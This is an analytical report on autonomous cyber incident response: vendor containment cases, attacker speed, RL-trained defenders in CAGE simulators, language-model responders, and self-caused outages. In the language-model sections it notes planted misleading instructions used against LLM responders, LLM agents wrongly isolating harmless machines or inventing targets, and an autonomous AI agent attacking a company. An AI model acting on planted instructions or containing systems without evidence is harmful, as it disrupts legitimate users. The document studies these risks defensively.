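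Microsoft also acts on weaker evidence on these servers. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that critical machines have less routine activity, so any alert on them is more significant. A domain controller handles everyone's logins, but people rarely run new programs on it, so a new program there may well be more suspicious than one on a laptop. According to the post, the approach let Defender disrupt attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it played a role, and in another 40% it let Defender act on weak signals. The post does not report how many mistakes the approach caused, although mistakes do the most harm on these machines.

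The effect of isolating a hospital device depends on what the device uses the network for. After suffering a cyberattack in March 2026, the US medical technology company Stryker told hospitals in its *Customer Updates* (2026) which products could work offline. These included one of its scanners and its SurgiCount and Triton devices, which operating theatres use to track surgical sponges and blood loss. SurgiCount and Triton could work offline for up to 30 days, but without real-time notifications or the link to patients' electronic records. Isolating devices like these would not halt an operation, but staff would lose some information they normally rely on.

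Hospitals may also cut off a healthy service as a precaution. Stryker heard that some hospitals or their record-keeping suppliers might have stopped receiving data through LIFENET, which carries patient data from Stryker's heart monitors and defibrillators, although the company found that LIFENET was working normally. If hospitals did pause it, they presumably made the decision themselves, but an autonomous system that blocked the same connection would have had the same effect on patients.

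An industrial controller is a small computer that runs physical equipment, for example by reading a pressure sensor and adjusting a valve many times a second. A controller cut off from the network may keep following its last instructions, but operators may no longer be able to see the pressure or change it. If other controllers depend on its readings, part of the plant may have to stop. Reconnecting the controller restores the network link but doesn't recover a spoiled batch or repair a damaged pump. When vendors describe containment as reversible, they mean that the setting can be undone, but the consequences in a factory or hospital may last longer.

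Industrial controllers often can't run endpoint software, so a response system may be unable to isolate them directly. But operators often supervise them from ordinary Windows computers. Microsoft limits its automatic isolation to workstations, which does not alone protect a workstation used to control a water plant from being isolated.

### The case for speed

An organisation could avoid many of these harms by having a person check each action. The argument against this is that the person would often be too late. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another, which it calls "breakout time". If an analyst opens an alert after half an hour, isolating one laptop will often no longer be enough. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds, so even Defender's 128 seconds at QNET would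 have been too slow in that case.

Criminals have also removed a delay that used to help defenders. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which then deploys the ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The figure measures the time to the hand-off, not the time to do damage, but a SOC that leaves the first infection until morning because it seems minor no longer has those eight hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, also warns that "minor" alerts can quickly become major compromises.

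Attacks also happen outside working hours. In June 2023, intruders began preparing to encrypt an industrial engineering company's machines on a Sunday evening, and tried to do so about half an hour later. According to Microsoft, Defender had by then contained the account they were using, and no machine running Defender was encrypted. When the intruders tried again with other accounts later that day, Defender contained those too. A small team with nobody on duty probably could not have matched this response.

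AI agents may shorten breakout times further. SANS, an organisation that sells security training, describes an incident in July 2026 in which an autonomous agent issued about 20,000 commands against a company. SANS also estimates that AI gains higher privileges and moves between machines about 47 times as fast as people do. At that speed, CrowdStrike's average breakout time would fall from 29 minutes to about 37 seconds. This calculation is crude because SANS derived its multiple from several other organisations' research, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. But even at ten times human speed, the average breakout would take under three minutes, and few SOCs could have a person review an alert and approve an action in that time.

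The same incident also shows that faster containment helps only once something has recognised the attack. The agent quietly probed the company for about three days before the full attack began on the fourth. The company's tools did detect the attack, but they rated the alerts' severity too low, and nobody on call received a page over the weekend. An autonomous system that relied on the same ratings might also have done nothing. SANS recommends better severity rules and decoy credentials that would expose an agent as soon as it tried them.

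The case for autonomous response is strongest for ransomware, where minutes can determine whether an attacker encrypts one machine or hundreds. Cutting the response from half an hour to two minutes gains little against an intruder who has been reading a company's email for two weeks. In Mandiant's latest figures, the median time intruders remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean operatives working as IT staff.

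### Microsoft's published cases

The most detailed evidence of benefit comes from an attack on a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. Microsoft's account begins when the intruder already controlled one of the institution's most powerful administrator accounts. On the second day, Defender contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to log in or gain access, but the intruder still had other accounts. On the fifth day, they used Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators send settings to many machines at once, to try to disable Defender and then to distribute ransomware.

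Defender responded to the first of these attempts with "predictive shielding", a feature that tries to anticipate an attacker's next step. It temporarily stopped machines from accepting new Group Policy settings, which protected about 85% of the devices from the instruction to disable Defender. Ten minutes later, the intruder tried to distribute the ransomware through Group Policy as well, and no machine was encrypted that way. The intruder also tried to encrypt machines directly over the network, and some of those attempts succeeded before Defender contained more than a dozen further accounts and devices.

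Microsoft reports an overall protection rate of about 97%, but describes it in different ways. In one place it is the share of attempted encryption activity that Defender blocked, and in another the share of targeted devices that were fully protected. The post also concludes that Defender saved 700 devices, a "97% protection rate", which would mean the attacker encrypted about 22 others. But elsewhere the post gives 700 as the number of devices that applied the Group Policy freeze, and some of these might have escaped the ransomware anyway.

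Still, this is impressive if it is even roughly right. An attacker with such powerful accounts could have encrypted much of the institution, and apparently encrypted only a small part of it. The freeze must also have blocked any legitimate changes administrators were trying to send to those machines. Microsoft does not report any disruption from this, and a few hours without new settings is probably minor compared with a ransomware attack. Defender's first containments came three days before the ransomware and showed that someone was attacking the institution with stolen accounts, but Microsoft does not describe what the institution's own staff did in those three days.

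The attack on the public sector organisation, which began in June 2025, lasted much longer. Within a day or so, the intruder had obtained credentials from the whole directory. According to Microsoft, Defender repeatedly blocked accounts, but the intruder switched to others, left, returned weeks later and reached at least 14 servers. Microsoft then activated predictive shielding, which in this form restricts accounts whose credentials an intruder has probably seen, before anyone misuses them. The intruder looked for other ways in, met further containment and stopped on 28 July.

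Microsoft credits predictive shielding with changing the outcome. The timing fits, and the intruder changed tactics once the most powerful accounts were out of reach. But the intruder had already gained read access to all the organisation's mailboxes, so they may have given up because of Defender or because they already had what they wanted.

Predictive shielding also makes the precision figures harder to interpret. Analysts can later check whether an intruder was using an account that Defender contained, but they can't observe whether an intruder would have used an account that it contained as a precaution. The owner of such an account loses access despite having done nothing wrong. Microsoft limits the disruption by blocking only new sessions in these cases.

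Microsoft states that Defender disrupts ransomware attacks in three minutes on average and acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident that an attack is present. Its documentation gives a precision of 99%, which allows a hundred times as many errors. Both figures could be correct if Defender is almost always right that an attack is under way but less often right about which machines and accounts are part of it. The 99% figure is the relevant one for someone whose account is wrongly disabled.

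Like the QNET case, these are successes that the seller chose to publish. They show that autonomous containment can stop a serious attack, but not how often it does, because they don't include the failures. They also don't show how much damage it prevents, because nobody knows what the attacks would have done without it.

DorFenigshtein describes one case that allows a rough comparison, in which a global company protected some of its domain controllers with Defender and others with a rival product. In the same attack, the intruders encrypted the controllers with the rival product, while Defender saved the rest. But the company did not assign the products at random, so the servers may have differed in other ways. The rival product may also have had its automatic actions switched off, and Microsoft is unlikely to have published the case if the rival product had done better.

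Microsoft already releases new detectors in stages, so it could produce stronger evidence without withholding protection from anyone for long. It could choose at random which customers receive a new action first, then compare the two groups' losses from attacks and the disruption from mistaken containments over the following weeks. The groups would have to be large because serious attacks are rare, but Microsoft has enough customers.

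### Privilege, reach and speed

A containment command has the same effect whatever the reason for it. A laptop that receives a valid isolation command disconnects from the network whether Defender correctly identified an attack, made a mistake, or is carrying out an order from an intruder with administrator access.

The properties that make an autonomous responder dangerous are largely the ones that make it useful, so designers cannot simply remove them. Intruders look for the most powerful accounts, so a responder has to be able to override even those. Intruders also look for unprotected machines. In the 2023 attack on the engineering company, they worked mostly from machines that did not run Defender, and Microsoft advises customers to cover as many machines as possible. But a service that covers every machine can also cut them all off by mistake, possibly within seconds.

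Administrators face the same problem with their ordinary tools. Group Policy was dangerous at the educational institution because every machine trusted it. Microsoft acknowledges that organisations must keep such mechanisms open for legitimate work and that locking them permanently "breaks operations". Security software is another trusted mechanism, and it usually has broad powers over the machines it protects.

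A tool that isolates every machine in a hospital for six hours does serious harm even if all the data survives. There is still a reasonable objection to calling these powers destructive, because isolation deletes nothing and an administrator can usually reverse it, whereas ransomware can destroy data for good. A tool that can only isolate machines is much less dangerous than one that can erase them, and partial containment of critical servers reduces the danger further.

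### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Stryker's own central management software to erase its computers on a very large scale. Stryker (2026) confirmed that they had misused Microsoft Intune, which organisations use to configure employees' devices and, when necessary, wipe them. Laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers stopped working.

The number of devices wiped is uncertain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices without using any malware* cites an unnamed source's figure of almost 80,000 within hours, while the attackers, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate, claimed more than 200,000. Stryker at first said the attackers had used no malware, but corrected this on 23 March, after investigators found a malicious file that had helped the attackers hide their activity. The file could not spread, and Stryker continued to attribute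 the disruption to an attack on its own Microsoft systems.

Stryker's products remained safe to use, but the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients had operations rescheduled because their custom implants were late. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an Iran-backed group had claimed responsibility. It also reported that the attack had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter earnings, but that the company expected no material effect on its full-year results. Stryker later fully restored all three operations.

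Intune is a device management product, not an incident response product, so this was not a takeover of an autonomous responder. But the attackers could do so much damage so quickly because the company had given one console control over devices around the world. A console that can isolate all of an organisation's machines has the same kind of control. Isolation is far less harmful than a wipe, though, since Microsoft warns that data on a wiped device cannot be recovered.

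A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to give each administrator only the permissions they need, to better protect administrators' logins and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping a device. A second approval works well for wiping, since a company rarely needs to erase a device within minutes. Applying the same rule to isolation would bring back the delay that autonomous response is meant to remove.

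## Trained policies and language models as responders

In the systems described so far, people decide in advance which action follows a given verdict. A customer writes a playbook, or a vendor sets a precision threshold and decides which machines to exempt. Researchers are now trying to build software that chooses the action itself. One approach trains the software by trial and error in a simulated network. Another uses a large language model to choose the next step.

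Trained policies and language models could each help with a weakness of fixed rules. The cost threshold treats containment as a single choice between acting and not acting, but an incident usually involves a series of choices, and nobody can write a rule for every possible series. For example, a responder might do best to examine a suspicious laptop first, or to protect the server that an intruder could reach from it.

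### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards. At each turn, it observes the state of the network, such as which machines have raised alerts, and takes an action, such as restoring one of them. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy determines which action the software takes in each state. Training gradually adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one complete simulated incident. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so researchers train it in a simulator, where its mistakes cannot cut off real users.

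Many of them use the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers' guide to the fourth. (The organiser, TTCP, is a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the defender protects a network of 13 machines from a scripted attacker who already has a foothold on one of them and is trying to reach an important "operational" server. The policy sees this network as 52 bits, four for each machine, and chooses from 145 possible actions, according to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). One action restores a machine to a known good state, which removes the intruder but interrupts anyone using the machine.

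The reward in CAGE 2 consists entirely of penalties, which *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists as follows.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user machine | 0.1 per turn |
| Attacker controls a server | 1 per turn |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per turn |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time |

These numbers determine how readily a policy should disrupt people. Suppose 50 turns remain and any intruder would stay on the machine for all of them without spreading. The policy would lose 5 points by ignoring a breached user machine, so restoring the machine, at a penalty of 1 point, is worthwhile if the probability of a breach is above 20%. It would lose 50 points by ignoring a breached server, so restoring the server at the same penalty is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%.

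CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for a needless interruption to either a directory server or a laptop, but for many organisations the interruption is far more disruptive on the server. A policy could therefore learn this reward perfectly and still be far too quick to restore servers.

The reward at least penalizes disruption. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the defender gets a perfect score of 0 only if the attacker gains no foothold and the defender restores nothing.

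The fourth challenge comes closer to measuring harm to users. Simulated users work on every machine, and the defenders lose points whenever a user can't work or can't reach a service. A failed task in an operational zone normally loses them 1 point, but it loses them 10 while that zone is running the current mission. Restoring a machine takes five turns, so the interrupted work could lose them up to 50 points during a mission but only 5 at a quieter time. Blocking traffic also loses points if it stops users from reaching a service they need. The designers still had to make up these penalties, but the penalties now depend on whom an action affects and when.

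### Policies that restore healthy machines

Even with this reward, trained policies disrupt many healthy machines. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two trained defenders that other researchers use as baselines for the fourth challenge. KEEP took its most disruptive action, restoring a machine, about 77 times in each 500-turn episode. An intruder was present in only 45.6% of those cases, so KEEP restored a healthy machine about 42 times per episode. Choosing machines at random would have been right about 19% of the time, so KEEP had learned something about where intruders were.

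The simulator also deducts 1 point for each restoration, a penalty missing from the organisers' reward tables. These deductions make up 41% of KEEP's total penalty. H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 51 points, about 40 of which came from restoring machines half as often. The size of this lead depends mostly on the restoration penalty the organisers chose. With the same behaviour, H-MARL Expert would lead by about 11 points if there were no penalty and by more than 200 if it were 5 points.

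In another test, a hand-written rule overrode KEEP whenever an intruder was actually present, using information that no real defender would have. The share of restorations performed on compromised machines rose to 65%, but the score did not measurably change. The combined system restored machines about 37 more times per episode, so it still reset healthy ones about 40 times, and the people using them got almost no benefit from the much higher precision.

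Changing the reward can help. Bates and colleagues trained policies on a corrected version of CAGE 2, some with the standard penalties and some with much simpler rewards. The simplest gave 1 point for each turn in which the attacker had compromised nothing and was still confined to the part of the network containing user machines. It had no penalty for restoring a machine, yet policies trained with it restored machines less often than those trained with the penalty. One plausible reason is that a policy can take only one action per turn, so a needless restoration wastes a turn it could have used against the attacker.

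The simpler reward also kept attackers away from most of the servers. They gained high-level access to machines in the operational part of the network 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 under the standard reward. But they disrupted the operational server itself more often (0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03), and in the worst 5% of test runs they held an average of 3.1 machines, compared with 2.0. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default, and their results in a second simulator support this more clearly. In CAGE 2, though, an organisation that cared mainly about the operational server, or about avoiding the worst outcomes, might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

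A reward can also be too simple. Policies that lost a point only when the attacker disrupted the operational server performed worst. As such a policy improves, disruptions become rarer, so it has fewer penalties to learn from.

### Language models that contain too much

A language model does not need this kind of training, because it can read logs, alerts and emails as text and apply security knowledge from its general training. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models from 2025 the tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset users' accounts, then ran each model through 40 simulated incidents of up to 15 steps. In each incident, an attacker used a phishing email to steal credentials, moved to other machines and tried to take data.

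All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually contained something harmless as well.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, among incidents where the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

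Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had the lowest rate of wrong containment because it acted less often. It contained nothing in 37.5% of the incidents, all of which involved a real attack, and when it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 (last column, calculated from the other two). Barnes instead describes Sonnet as partly calibrated, citing its longer investigations and its low rate of wrong containment. With only 40 incidents per model, the differences in the last column could easily be chance.

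Roughly three in ten of the models' containments were wrong, a precision of about 70%. In at least 45% of cases, the models had not first looked up trustworthy evidence about the target. These figures aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's 99%, because Barnes planted misleading instructions in the evidence, which is a form of attack on the responder. Newer models may also do better.

The scoring in OpenSec is flawed because it rewards containment on weak evidence. A correct containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point up to a cap, and a missed attack carries no direct penalty. Containing a target therefore raises the expected score whenever the target is more than one-third likely to be malicious, and at even lower probabilities once a model reaches the cap. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score despite its wrong containments, and Sonnet got the lowest. Barnes did not train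 these four models on the score and warns against using it alone to decide whether a model is ready for deployment. A model trained on the score could learn to contain almost everything.

### Simulating a response before choosing it

A language model can also propose an action that sounds sensible but makes no sense for the network, such as isolating a server that doesn't exist. Researchers call this a hallucination. The model may also lose track of what it has already found or done as an incident produces more text.

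Gao, Hammar and Li try to reduce both problems in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) by having the model simulate the consequences of an action before choosing it. They fine-tuned a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples from incident data. The model handles an incident in four stages.

In the first stage, perception, the model reads the logs and estimates how far the response has got by answering six yes-or-no questions about whether the response has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. In tests, it got all six right 98% of the time. In the second stage, reasoning, the model infers the attacker's likely tactics and predicts the alerts that should come next.

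In the planning stage, the model proposes three possible actions. It simulates three complete recoveries for each action, predicting the effect of every step until all six answers are yes, and averages their durations. In the action stage, it selects the action with the shortest average recovery time. If the alerts that follow differ greatly from its predictions, GPT-5.2 suggests a different explanation of the attack, and the model plans again.

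This is also how the model filters out invented actions. An action that would achieve nothing should lead to a longer simulated recovery, so the model should reject it. Gao and colleagues also treat predictions that don't match the real alerts as likely hallucinations. But the same model generates the action and simulates its effects. If it invents a server that doesn't exist, it may also predict that isolating the server will work. Running three simulations can average out random errors, but not an error that appears in all three. Comparing predictions with real alerts is a better check because the alerts come from outside the model, but this comparison happens after the action has been taken.

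Gao and colleagues tested the agent against DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on four datasets of logged incidents. All four systems failed to complete the recovery at similar rates, but the new agent recovered up to 23% faster. The researchers measured time in actions, not minutes. Each action counted as one unit, plus another if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and an action that did not lead to recovery counted as 20. Isolating one laptop would therefore take as long as shutting down a whole office, and the measure did not include lost work. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its explanations, so it was grading work it had contributed to.

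The agent has not run on a live network, and the tests did not measure harm to legitimate users. There is some reason to worry about such harm, because the agent predicted alerts much less accurately for normal activity than for the most common kinds of attack. The incidents were also short, typically needing five actions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the agent loses context in a long one. The agent took 20 minutes on average to plan those five actions on a powerful processor. If each action takes equal time to plan, the first would be ready after about four minutes, nearly twice as long as Defender's whole response at QNET.

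### Taking the decision away from the language model

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, argue that a language model should not choose containment actions. A company's machines may make more than a million recurring login connections a day, too many to fit in a prompt, and a model that sees only some of them may guess at the rest. Their system stores the logins as a network of connected machines and condenses the part around a suspicious machine into 64 numbers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning uses these numbers to choose a response. A language model then explains the decision to an analyst, and a second model checks that the evidence supports it.

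The tested policy can investigate incidents but not contain them. Four of its five actions query a source of evidence, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict. None of them isolates a machine or disables an account, so the tests measure only how well the policy investigates.

For these tests, Vallabhaneni and colleagues used recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include an attack simulated by testers. On eight days of data not used to train the policy, its precision was 91% and its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 87%. They compared these results with the published results of four other detectors, and SENTINEL-RL had the best precision. They also claim it had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but their table lists 0.92 for a detector called LMDetect and 0.89 for SENTINEL-RL.

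The system took a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen. Writing the explanation took more than half of that time, while the policy took about 0.04 seconds. The total does not include the analyst's decision time.

In training, the policy earned 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. This makes a false alarm as bad as a missed attack, so the policy should call an attack whenever the probability is above 50%, whether the machine is a laptop or a directory server. Vallabhaneni and colleagues elsewhere describe a reward that penalises disruption to the business, but they do not report testing it. They also describe a simulated copy of the network for trying out containment and a script for reversing each action, but report no results for either. Recorded logins could not have shown how containment affects users, because the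 recorded activity stays the same whatever the policy decides.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) leaves the decision to the language model but restricts the form it can take. For each agent, a file called a manifest lists the permitted actions and the information a report must contain. The model can search the telemetry a limited number of times, but it can't change anything directly. It must finish with a report in a fixed format that names an action and a target. Ordinary software then checks that the format is correct and that the manifest permits the action. If the model recommends blocking a server but leaves out the report, the server is not blocked.

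This stops a model from inventing a new kind of action, but not yet from inventing a target. A third check, that the target appears in the telemetry the model retrieved, runs only after the trial ends, so a correctly formatted request to block a made-up address would go through. Barbieri and colleagues plan to run this check before each action, though matching targets to telemetry is harder when the same machine or person appears under several names.

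In 18 trials on Perry, a testbed that emulates a small company's network, a language-model agent defended against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its instructions, and the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Four of those failures resulted from malformed reports, and in the fifth the model classified the attack as unconfirmed. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two.

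All 13 blocks hit the right target, including one that a simple rule would have gotten wrong. In that case, a web server was exchanging data with an outside address that hosted both the company's monitoring software and the attacker's control program. The agent blocked only the connection to the attacker's program, so the monitoring kept working.

But every trial contained an attack. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often an agent would block something harmless on an ordinary day, when it would do most of its work. They tested only one attack scenario and one type of action. They also did not compare their design with a model that could reply freely, so the trials don't show that the restrictions improve the agent's decisions.

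Only 18 of the 36 planned trials ran. The companies hosting the models rejected the requests for the other 18, either because a model's name no longer worked or because a model did not accept one of the settings. Leaving these trials out is fair if the aim is to measure how well the agents perform. However, an organisation that depended on such an agent would have had no automated response in those 18 attacks, and might not have discovered the problem until the first attack.

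### How playbooks, policies and language models fail

Suppose a company switches to new backup software one night, and every server starts sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address. A playbook that isolates any server that does this will isolate them all. If the playbook has no such rule, it will do nothing, even when someone is stealing the data. But staff can at least read the rules beforehand, predict what will happen, and correct the mistake the next day.

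Staff can't read a trained policy in the same way. If the backups in its simulator never changed, its response will depend on which training situation the current one resembles and on how heavily the reward penalised disruption. To correct it, somebody has to change the simulator or the reward and retrain it, which can also alter its behaviour in other situations. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with the same repaired procedure, changing only the random starting conditions, and the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

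A language model might do better than both, because it could find the email announcing the new software and understand it. It could also miss that email among thousands of log entries, or cite one that does not exist. A mistaken report could pass all three checks in PocketAgents, because the backup address is real and appears in the telemetry, and blocking it is a permitted action. The agent would be less likely to make the mistake if someone had already added the new service to the file that describes the company's network.

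The mistakes are also likely to differ in scale. A bad playbook rule fails on every machine that meets its conditions, and a trained policy can fail just as consistently wherever the state looks the same. A language model's answers vary more between runs, which may spread its errors out but makes them harder to reproduce and fix. If many customers use the same model with the same instructions, though, it could still make the same mistake about a software update for all of them.

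### From a simulator to a working network

Simulators leave out much of what makes containment risky. In CAGE 2, for example, the attacker and the defender take turns in a fixed order, but real attackers don't take turns. Bates and colleagues varied the order in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. With their simplest reward, the attacker held an average of 0.9 machines when it always moved first, but 6.9 when the order was random and it could sometimes move twice in a row.

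Attackers also don't follow a known script. Rice and colleagues changed the attacker in CAGE 4 so that it gained full control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because this attacker did more harm. But when the rule with visibility of every intruder intervened in KEEP's decisions, the two together avoided about two-thirds of the extra loss, so a better-informed defender could have prevented much of it.

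False alarms are also easier to handle in a simulator. In CAGE 4, each task a simulated user performs has about a 1% chance of triggering one. These alarms are scattered at random, so a policy trained on them isn't trained to handle a faulty update that makes every machine look infected at once. The simulated users don't call the SOC, find a way around a block, or lose work because of it.

Failures in simulation are probably stronger evidence than successes. If a policy resets healthy machines dozens of times per episode in a small network with a simple attacker, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful in a larger, messier network. Success in the small network could depend on simplifications that a real network lacks. Simulators are still useful for comparing designs, as with the different rewards in CAGE 2, and for finding faults before they cause harm.

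Rice and colleagues know of no organisation whose working network uses a response policy trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers could test the newer designs alongside human analysts, as Blackpoint did with its agent, and record what each design would have done over several months of ordinary work. This would show how often each design would have cut off a harmless user, a figure that nobody has published for SENTINEL-RL, PocketAgents or Gao and colleagues' agent. Learning how an attacker would react to being cut off would still require a testbed like Perry or a real attack.

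## Outages that defenders caused themselves

In a self-inflicted outage, the defender's own tools or actions cause the loss of service. Organisations have caused such outages for years with defences far simpler than the newest AI responders, and a few have explained them in detail. Most of the well-documented cases have no reported AI involvement, and in one of them a person gave the harmful command. They are still useful evidence about autonomous response, because an AI system that disables an account or reroutes traffic would use the same controls and much of the same information.

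The six main cases differ mostly in what went wrong. A more accurate attack detector would have helped in at most two of them.

| Case | Date | What went wrong | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | April 2025 | False input | Automatic account blocks |
| Microsoft Defender and DigiCert | April to May 2026 | Detection rule too broad | Automatic removal of certificates |
| Microsoft Azure | July 2024 | Defence failed to switch off cleanly | Automatic traffic routing |
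| Cloudflare | February 2025 | Action aimed at a whole service | A human operator |
| GitHub | Described in 2026 | Emergency rules kept too long | Automatic blocks under rules that staff had added |
| Unnamed organisation | Spring 2025 | Correct action that analysts did not recognise | Automatic containment by Defender |

### False alerts about leaked passwords

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained refresh tokens belonging to some of its users. Anyone who copied a token might be able to renew an application's access and get into the user's account. Microsoft normally logs only information about these tokens, not the tokens themselves. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, which should have required at most one extra login from each affected user.

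However, the invalidation also raised alerts in Entra ID Protection, the part of Microsoft's cloud directory that estimates whether somebody has compromised an account. The alerts wrongly indicated that the users' credentials had leaked. Accounts that had shown no risk jumped to high risk, and Entra locked users out in organisations that block high-risk accounts.

Sources differ on when the lockouts happened. Microsoft's notice to customers puts the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) repeats that date. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by an administrator who lost access on the Saturday morning and found the revocation in the audit log at 05:01 UTC on 19 April. The log is better evidence because software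 recorded it at the time. Since 05:01 also falls within the hours Microsoft gave, the notice is probably a day out. Microsoft may also have sent a second batch of alerts on the Sunday, but the lockouts had begun by 19 April.

Microsoft said only that it had logged tokens for a small percentage of users, which could still be a lot of people. Entra blocked one account in one administrator's organisation and about half a dozen in another, whose administrator posted on Reddit. The repair was simple for anyone who could reset their own password. Office 365 for IT Pros described the timing as somewhat lucky because the holiday weekend gave administrators time to fix accounts, though it may have been less lucky for anyone working that weekend with no IT staff on duty.

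Customers also struggled to find out what had happened. The service health dashboard showed no Entra problem in the administrator's organisation, and Microsoft's support staff gave inconsistent explanations. They told one customer that a regional outage was the cause, though nobody had reported one. Microsoft later told TechRadar that it had notified every affected customer.

Neither account attributes the mistake to AI. A clean-up procedure produced the false alerts, and Entra handled them as it would have handled real ones. A better model for recognising stolen passwords would not have helped, because the false alerts entered the system after the detection stage.

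According to the Reddit post, the blocked accounts had no suspicious logins or other warnings, and all of them used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A system that waited for another sign of compromise would not have blocked these accounts. It would also respond later to genuine leaks, since an attacker may have a password for days before trying it. But a leaked password does much less damage when the attacker also needs the second proof. Under the cost rule, containment therefore avoids a smaller loss for these accounts, so a system should require a higher probability of compromise before locking them.

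### A detection rule that matched trusted certificates

Companies such as DigiCert issue digital certificates, which let a computer check who runs a website or who published a program. Windows keeps a list of root certificates and trusts other certificates that trace back to one of them, so removing a single root can make many genuine websites and programs appear untrustworthy.

In the spring of 2026, Microsoft Defender labelled some of DigiCert's legitimate root certificates as a trojan and, on some customers' machines, deleted them. DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, including several connected with a malware campaign, according to Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. Microsoft wanted to protect customers quickly, so it added a rule to catch malicious certificates. The rule reached customers in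 an update on 30 April, but it was too broad and also matched the legitimate roots.

Microsoft then corrected the rule. By 4 May, DigiCert was assuring customers in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026) that its certificates were safe and that Defender should restore any missing ones automatically after an update. Hanspal calls the April security incident "a separate event", while Underhill reports that Microsoft wrote the rule because of it. Both descriptions are defensible, since the attackers had not compromised the roots, but Microsoft would have had no reason to write the rule without the incident.

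There is no public count of the machines affected. Some of the worst damage came from people who believed the alert. Because a malware warning about a certificate often points to a serious compromise, some organisations rebuilt entire systems that had nothing wrong with them. Defender can restore a certificate, but not a machine that its owner has already erased. When an organisation estimates the harm from a false alarm, it should include what its own staff are likely to do in response, which in this case could do far more damage than the automated action.

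Neither Hanspal nor Underhill mentions AI, and Microsoft said the fault was in its detection logic. But the deletions were automated, so the case is close to autonomous response even if the rule was simple.

Checking how common DigiCert's root certificates were might have prevented the deletions. They are on ordinary Windows computers everywhere, and malware is very unlikely to appear on nearly all of those computers overnight. This is another example of the base-rate problem, but an unusually easy one to solve. Underhill advises organisations to test Defender updates on a few machines first, which would probably have exposed the mistake but also delays protection against new malware.

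### A defence that did not switch off cleanly

On 30 July 2024, many customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had trouble connecting to it after a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. The Stack's *A DDoS attack triggered Azure outage* (2024) reported that Microsoft first said an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". The outage is still a tempting example of a defence that made an attack worse.

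Microsoft revised the explanation within two days, according to an update to Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024). The fullest version is Microsoft's preliminary review, which Workspot, an affected company, passed on to its customers in *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024). According to that review, the attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and Azure's protection stopped it automatically with little effect on customers.

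The outage began at 11:45, an hour after the attack had ended, as the protection was switching off and returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power cut had left one European site unable to receive the new routes, so traffic within Europe kept passing through the protection system. According to Microsoft, this alone would have done no harm. But an older configuration error, unrelated to the attack, was sending traffic from outside Europe to the same system. The system became congested, and connections slowed or failed in several regions.

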